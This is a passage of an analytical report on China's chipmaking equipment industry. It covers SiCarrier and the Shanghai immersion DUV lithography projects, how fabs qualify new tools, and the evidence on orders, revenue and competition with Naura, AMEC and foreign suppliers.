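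The missing lithography machine is probably from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, and that SiCarrier was a shareholder in the start-up. According to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), the newspaper reported a year later that Yuliangsheng had been spun out of SiCarrier. SiCarrier's reported machine and Yuliangsheng's are both for 28 nm chips, so they may well be the same project, but no source states this outright.

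People familiar with the 2025 trial told the Financial Times that early results were promising. SMIC aimed to use the machine with multi-patterning to make 7 nm chips, and the sources thought 5 nm might also be possible, at a lower yield. According to TrendForce's summary, a new DUV machine typically needs at least a year of adjustment before it is stable enough for production. Nobody has published the machine's alignment accuracy or speed, the two figures that matter most for multi-patterning.

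SiCarrier is also investing in EUV through a project internally code-named "Mount Everest". The Financial Times's sources said in 2025 that it was at an early stage. *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025) describes SiCarrier as leading a Chinese EUV effort. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine, but none of these reports links the prototype to "Mount Everest". *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) says the prototype had made no chips by August 2026.

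WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines. He also acknowledged that the country still relied on DUV, according to *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). Huawei is meanwhile trying to get more performance from its chips by rearranging circuits to shorten the distance signals travel.

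### Who is making the Shanghai machines?

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion DUV machines. It cited two people familiar with the situation and did not name the company. Later reports give different names and numbers:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Maker | Machines |
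|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July | The Information | Not named | About 5 planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027 |
| 29 July | Reuters | Shanghai Aishengna | Production begun, deliveries expected in 2026 |
| 30 July | DIGITIMES | Shanghai Aishengna | First 5 delivered |
| 8 September | Financial Times | Yuliangsheng | 12 due by the end of 2026 |

The evidence better supports Aishengna as the company in The Information's report. Reuters got the name from a single anonymous source, who said Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's established lithography company. But Reuters also found records showing Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). If the two companies are working on the same machine, the July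 and September reports could both be right about who makes it.

That wouldn't explain the jump from five machines to twelve. The plan may have grown, or the two figures may count different things. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) notes the discrepancy but doesn't resolve it. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says the first five had already arrived, which is hard to reconcile with Reuters's report a day earlier that the deliveries were still to come.

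SiCarrier's part in this is uncertain. Corporate records show that two Shanghai state-owned shareholders own Aishengna, so SiCarrier has no direct stake in it. The Korean journalist 배 (2026), in *[중국판 ASML 프로젝트] ②'아이성나'로 이어지는 DUV 생태계 해부*, found no official confirmation that SiCarrier or Huawei plays a direct role. The known connection is through Yuliangsheng and its staff.

### How close China is to replacing ASML

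A dozen machines would be an achievement. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to make immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale only in the mid-2030s, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). A dozen machines is not commercial scale, so the news doesn't yet prove that forecast wrong. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and plans to raise capacity by about 30 per cent in 2027, according to 吳 (2026) in *中國推進國產DUV曝光機量產 半導體設備自主化再跨一步*. Analysts at JP Morgan added that making a handful of machines is very different from making ones that maintain their yield, alignment and speed over thousands of wafers.

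The machines also depend on foreign parts. The Financial Times's sources said Yuliangsheng uses projection lenses from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry sources suggested the lenses could come from China's second-hand market. If so, the supply of used lenses may limit production until a Chinese company can make the lenses itself. Late deliveries of Japanese components have already slowed output in 2026, according to 吳. Huawei is investing in Chinese makers of optics and light sources to close these gaps.

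By September 2026, SMIC had bought Yuliangsheng machines and was testing them, and Huawei was testing them on its own production lines. The machines are ultimately meant for AI processors, but the tests used simpler chips, and SMIC still relied on ASML for production. According to Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*, UBS estimated that Chinese lithography was roughly where ASML had been in 2004 and that Chinese machines would need several more years to approach ASML's productivity.

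SMEE may offer a second source. It showed a 28 nm immersion machine at SEMICON China in March 2026 and said customers were in the final stage of validating it. In November, SMEE claimed that more than 90 per cent of the key components in its machines for making chips on wafers came from Chinese suppliers, and that the machines were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). But the claim doesn't specify immersion machines, and SMEE also makes older types of lithography machine.

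For now, the Chinese machines are mainly insurance against losing access to ASML's. They can't print finer patterns than the ASML machines that Chinese fabs already own, so they wouldn't by themselves make better AI chips possible. They would matter most if Western governments stopped ASML from selling or servicing DUV machines in China, as a bill in the US Congress would do for several leading chipmakers. Even then, China can so far build the machines only in small numbers, and multi-patterning would make the shortage worse because every extra exposure takes up machine time.

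## Readiness, customers and foreign suppliers' sales

Before a fab uses a new tool in production, it tests the tool for months or years, a process called qualification. The Chinese lithography machines at SMIC are still in qualification, and every tool in SiCarrier's catalogue has to qualify separately. By December 2026 there was fairly good evidence that Chinese fabs had bought some of SiCarrier's tools, but almost none about how many had qualified.

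### How a fab qualifies a tool

The details vary from fab to fab, but qualification usually goes something like this:

1. The toolmaker processes sample wafers at its own site, and the fab measures the results.
2. The fab installs one tool and runs test wafers through it to check film thickness, etch depth, stray particles and contamination.
3. Engineers adjust the recipe (the gas flows, pressures, temperatures and power settings for a step) until the results match those of the tool already in use.
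4. The fab splits batches of real product. Half the wafers go through the new tool for one step and half through the old tool, with every other step the same. The fab then compares the yield and reliability of the finished chips.
5. The tool runs at production pace for months, which shows how often it breaks down and whether its results drift.
6. The fab installs more units and checks that they all behave alike. Its own customers may also have to approve the change.

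The fourth step is especially slow. An advanced wafer can spend two or three months in the fab, so four rounds of adjustment could take most of a year. Small differences in yield are also hard to detect. Suppose that yield varies from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the fab wants to detect a loss of half a point. For that loss to be twice the standard error of the comparison, the fab needs this many wafers from each tool:

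n = 2 × (2 × 5 / 0.5)² = 800

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a demonstration at a toolmaker's site can't settle whether a tool is good enough.

Even a signed acceptance certificate may not be final. 晶升股份, a Nanjing equipment maker, explained why it had lowered its 2025 revenue in *关于2025年年度报告信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026), a reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange. It had shipped and installed some machines, and the customer had accepted them, but its auditors delayed recognizing the revenue after looking at how the machines were running and how much the customer had paid. An order for a SiCarrier tool is therefore weaker evidence of readiness than a delivery, and a delivery is weaker evidence than regular use in production.

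### Were the tools ready in March 2025?

Du Lijun said SiCarrier's diffusion, etching and thin-film tools already supported mass production, but two months later two people told Pan and colleagues that most of the line-up was not ready for production. In a March client note, analysts at the brokerage Bernstein had written that it seemed "nearly impossible" for so young a company to have developed such complex machines and completed the verification.

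Du may have meant only that SiCarrier had designed the tools for mass production. If he meant that fabs could already rely on all of them, he contradicted the Reuters sources. His three groups appear to cover all 17 process tools in the 30-item catalogue, so if they had all been ready, so would most of the line-up.

Bernstein's argument is about how long SiCarrier had had to develop and qualify its tools. At the time of the fair, SiCarrier's parent company was 43 months old and the subsidiary that exhibited was 33 months old. The engineers may have been working for longer, since SiCarrier reportedly grew out of a Huawei unit that already made chip tools. But an early start on design helps only to a limited extent, because the later stages of qualification require a working tool in a customer's fab.

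The doubters have the better case. Du was promoting his company's products, and in the remarks Chen reports, he named no customer or model. Later reporting also fits the doubts. In September 2025, TrendForce's *China's Chip Tool Maker SiCarrier Reportedly Hits RMB65B Valuation, Secures Billion-Yuan Orders* (2025) cited a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that SiCarrier would speed up mass production of its equipment in 2026, especially tools for advanced chips. SiCarrier had also reportedly set up a facility in Shanghai to test domestic equipment faster. Both steps would make sense for a company whose advanced tools were not yet in wide use.

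The best outside evidence of sales is for tools that Du did not mention. In May 2025 TechInsights wrote that some of SiCarrier's metrology and inspection tools had achieved commercial success with leading Chinese fabs. It makes sense that these would sell first, because a fab can try them with little risk to its product. A faulty etcher destroys chips, but most measuring tools don't alter the wafer, so a fab can measure the same wafers on a SiCarrier tool and a KLA tool and compare the readings. Two of the sources who spoke to Pan and colleagues also thought measurement was SiCarrier's best opportunity, because no Chinese company dominated it yet.

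### The fear of leaks to Huawei

Qualification also requires trust, because a toolmaker's engineers work beside the fab's engineers to find out why a step goes wrong. The toolmaker's engineers may see the recipe, which can take years of trial and error to develop. Three of the sources who spoke to Pan and colleagues said some Chinese chipmakers were reluctant to use SiCarrier's tools because they feared their trade secrets would reach Huawei. One source called this a bigger problem than the product itself.

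The fear is understandable, even though Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier. Huawei designs chips and has links to several fabs, so a chipmaker's recipes could reach a competitor through SiCarrier. None of the sources described a leak, but the worry alone could slow SiCarrier down, since a toolmaker improves its machines by learning from problems in its customers' fabs. The same source thought that SiCarrier would have to separate completely from Huawei to grow big, and would still need several years to validate and improve its products.

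Huawei's influence may also help SiCarrier find customers. According to Stanciuc, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Huawei was helping makers of lithography equipment get their machines into Chinese fabs, including SMIC. Lin Qingyuan, a Bernstein analyst, described Huawei's role as project management. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) similarly called the company a central organiser of the domestic supply chain. These reports are about lithography, so they don't show that Huawei has placed SiCarrier's etchers or deposition tools in any fab. Even if it did, a fab might accept a tool for political reasons but not run its most valuable recipes on it.

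### Orders, revenue and valuation

Pan and colleagues' sources said that some Chinese foundries (contract chipmakers) had bought SiCarrier equipment to show support for a government venture. Purchases of that kind say little about quality. The later claims are larger, but most of them are anonymous:

| Date | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Process tools support mass production | Company statement |
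| May 2025 | Most of the line-up is not ready for production | Two anonymous sources |
| May 2025 | Some foundries have bought tools to show support | Anonymous sources |
| May 2025 | Leading Chinese fabs have bought some measuring tools | Named research firm |
| September 2025 | Orders exceed 10 billion yuan, and customers include SMIC and Hua Hong | Anonymous sources |
| September 2025 | Revenue will reach 4.5 billion yuan in 2025 | Anonymous forecast |
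| September 2025 | The business is worth 65 billion yuan without lithography | Press report |
| March 2026 | SiCarrier is absent from SEMICON China | Press report from a public event |

The September figure of 10 billion yuan in orders is plausible, since it would cover most of the 12 billion yuan in revenue that Jiemian's sources expected over two years (4.5 billion in 2025 and 7.5 billion in 2026). But the orders and the forecasts come from the same report, so they don't confirm each other. Neither SMIC nor Hua Hong appears to have confirmed that it is a customer. Hua Hong also makes mostly older kinds of chip, so its orders would be weak evidence about AI processors.

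The longer forecasts look optimistic. The sources expected revenue of 16.9 billion yuan in 2028, which would require growth of about 55 per cent a year from 2025. They also expected a profit of 2 billion yuan by 2027. If revenue grew at a steady rate between 2026 and 2028, that profit would be about 18 per cent of 2027 revenue of about 11.3 billion yuan. Such a margin would be surprising for a newcomer still qualifying many of its products, since Naura kept only about 14 per cent of its revenue as profit in 2025.

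The reported valuation fell from the 80 billion yuan that Shenzhen sought in May 2025 to 65 billion in September. This may not reflect a loss of investor confidence, because the two figures may have been calculated differently. The $2.8 billion the city hoped to raise is about 20 billion yuan, a quarter of the 80 billion. If investors were buying new shares, the 80 billion would include their money, and the business would have been worth 60 billion beforehand. It is unclear whether the 65 billion also includes new investment. Reuters described the May fundraising as SiCarrier's first, while STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, said in September that the company was in its second round of outside financing. An earlier round may have closed in between.

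SiCarrier does not appear to have published its actual 2025 revenue or the result of the fundraising. Jiemian's sources expected the company to move towards a stock market listing around 2027, which would require audited accounts.

It is unclear why SiCarrier was absent from SEMICON China in March 2026. It had attended another equipment fair the previous September, so it had not stopped going to fairs after its debut. TrendForce called the absence unexpected but gave no reason. SiCarrier may have had nothing new ready to show, or it may have had enough customers and wanted no more attention from Washington.

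### How much foreign equipment SiCarrier could replace

Chinese toolmakers had a small share of their home market when SiCarrier made its debut. In 2024, domestic machines made up 11.3 per cent of China's wafer fabrication equipment purchases, according to TechInsights data cited by Pan and colleagues. Jiemian put the domestic share for nine key kinds of front-end equipment below 10 per cent, and close to zero for chips at 7 nm and below. SMIC has relied on foreign suppliers for its advanced production, and Fortune linked tools from two American companies, Lam Research and Applied Materials, to the Mate 60 Pro chip.

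The domestic share has probably risen since. Naura's sales of chip equipment grew by more than 50 per cent in 2025, according to *Building for the next leg of WFE growth*, by the brokerage analysts Zhang and Guo (2026). If every Chinese toolmaker had grown by 50 per cent while China's total spending stayed flat, the share would have reached about 17 per cent. This is a rough calculation, and Naura may well have grown faster than its smaller rivals.

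SiCarrier could have contributed only a little to this. Jiemian put China's semiconductor equipment market at $49.6 billion in 2024. SiCarrier's forecast revenue of 4.5 billion yuan is about $620 million at the exchange rate Reuters used in May 2025, or 1.25 per cent of that market. The forecast is for 2025 and the market figure is for 2024, but no reasonable adjustment for the different years would make SiCarrier a large supplier.

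Stewart Randall wrote in TechNode that China was by far the largest market for Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron, and gave their 2024 sales there. His figures for Lam don't match its total revenue. He put its China sales at $7.3 billion, or 42 per cent of revenue, which implies a total of $17.4 billion. Lam's revenue in its 2024 financial year was $14.9 billion, and 42 per cent of that is about $6.3 billion, which is the figure used in the table.

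| Company | What the figure covers | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Sales in China, 2024 | 10.1 billion |
| Lam Research | Sales in China, 2024 | About 6.3 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | Sales in China, 2024 | 5.4 billion |
| Naura | All revenue, 2025 | About 5.4 billion |
| SiCarrier | Forecast revenue, 2025 | About 0.6 billion |
| SiCarrier | Forecast revenue, 2028 | About 2.3 billion |

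SiCarrier's sales forecast for 2025 is about 3 per cent of what the three foreign companies sold in China in 2024. Its forecast for 2028 is about a tenth of that 2024 total, which would be a real loss for them if SiCarrier took the sales from them and not from other Chinese toolmakers. However, SiCarrier couldn't compete for all of the foreign companies' sales because its catalogue has gaps.

KLA may have the most to lose if SiCarrier's measuring tools work well, because fabs have few domestic alternatives and the evidence of SiCarrier's sales is strongest for these tools.

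Foreign suppliers have enough customers for now. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Chip Toolmakers Post 400% Profit Surge* (2026), the AI boom had stretched waiting times for some of their machines to up to 24 months by August 2026. That gives Chinese toolmakers an opening, because chipmakers such as SMIC and the memory maker CXMT are expanding and don't want to wait. Staff at SiCarrier's booth had quoted Randall 6 to 12 months for an etcher in March 2025. A fab that needs the capacity may accept a somewhat worse tool that arrives a year earlier, though it still has to qualify the tool after delivery.

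### Naura, AMEC and a crowded market

SiCarrier wants to overtake Naura and AMEC, according to four people who spoke to Pan and colleagues. Its patents suggest a far broader range of products than either company offers. But Naura's revenue in 2025 was 39.4 billion yuan, almost nine times SiCarrier's forecast for that year.

Naura's results also show how expensive the business is. Zhang and Guo report that its revenue rose by 31 per cent in 2025 but its profit fell by 1.8 per cent, because it spent more on research and hiring and absorbed a newly acquired company. They attribute weak margins at the end of the year mainly to more intensive product validation. Bernstein's *China Semicap* (2026), a note on a call with Naura and AMEC, forecasts that orders will keep growing strongly in 2026 but that profitability will remain under pressure. But a table that ChinaTechNews reproduces puts AMEC's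 expected profit growth for the first half of the year at 282 to 311 per cent.

Qualification remains a hurdle even for an established company like AMEC. In August 2026, three people told Reuters that Samsung and SK Hynix were evaluating AMEC's tools for their factories in China. According to TechNode's *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly evaluate Chinese AMEC tools for China fabs* (2026), neither had confirmed an order, and the tools had not necessarily passed production qualification. SiCarrier is further from winning such customers because it is on the US Entity List, and both Korean companies still depend on American equipment even as they hedge against American restrictions.

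SiCarrier's rivals are also broadening their ranges, mainly by buying other companies. Naura has taken control of Kingsemi, which makes resist-coating machines, and AMEC has bought a controlling stake in Hangzhou Sizone, which makes polishing machines. SiCarrier's catalogue includes neither type. Liu (2026) reports in *China chip toolmakers move to consolidate in self-reliance drive* that Piotech, a deposition specialist, plans to buy a company that makes PVD, CVD and etching equipment, which SiCarrier also offers. Piotech's largest shareholder is the national Big Fund, while SiCarrier belongs to Shenzhen, so different parts of the Chinese state are paying to develop similar machines.

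This duplication is common across the industry. Wang Zhiyue, who heads the secretariat of a Chinese equipment makers' association, said in Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026) that many kinds of equipment had more than 10 or even 20 Chinese developers, with no major differences between their products. He described price wars and expected the top three companies in each category to pull clearly ahead. The problem is less severe in front-end equipment, SiCarrier's main business, because it takes more money and time to develop. AMEC's chairman, Yin Zhiyao, also called consolidation inevitable, but his company is making acquisitions, so he has an interest in saying so.

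There are good arguments for a broad range of tools. The steps of multi-patterning depend closely on one another, so a company that makes the deposition, etch and measuring tools can tune them together. It can also reuse software, wafer-handling robots and power systems across its products. Demand is growing too. 周 and 李 estimate that a production line at 5 nm or below needs several times the equipment spending of a 28 nm line with the same capacity, and that etch and deposition take a growing share of that spending.

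Each of SiCarrier's thirty tools needs its own qualification tests, so the company has to divide its engineers among them. Its foreign rivals can more easily afford this work. Tokyo Electron expected to spend 250 billion yen on research in its 2026 financial year, according to a March 2026 profile in China Electronics News. That is about 12 billion yuan, more than twice SiCarrier's forecast revenue for 2025. The 20 billion yuan that Shenzhen hoped to raise would cover less than two years of research at that rate.

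SiCarrier's measurement tools are the most valuable part of its range. Its etch and deposition tools mostly duplicate those of Naura, AMEC and Piotech, which already have customers and have been improving their tools for longer. A fab can still benefit from a second or third domestic supplier, which provides a backup and puts pressure on prices.

Another toolmaker won't necessarily give China more machines, though. *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion* (Chen, 2026) describes one of the industry's strongest growth cycles in years, and by November 2026 Chinese toolmakers had record orders extending into 2027. But *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) warns that limited deliveries of components could delay these orders, and Wang said toolmakers were already scrambling for supplies. If shortages of pumps, valves and power supplies are limiting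 production, another company making etchers may simply take parts that existing ones would have used.
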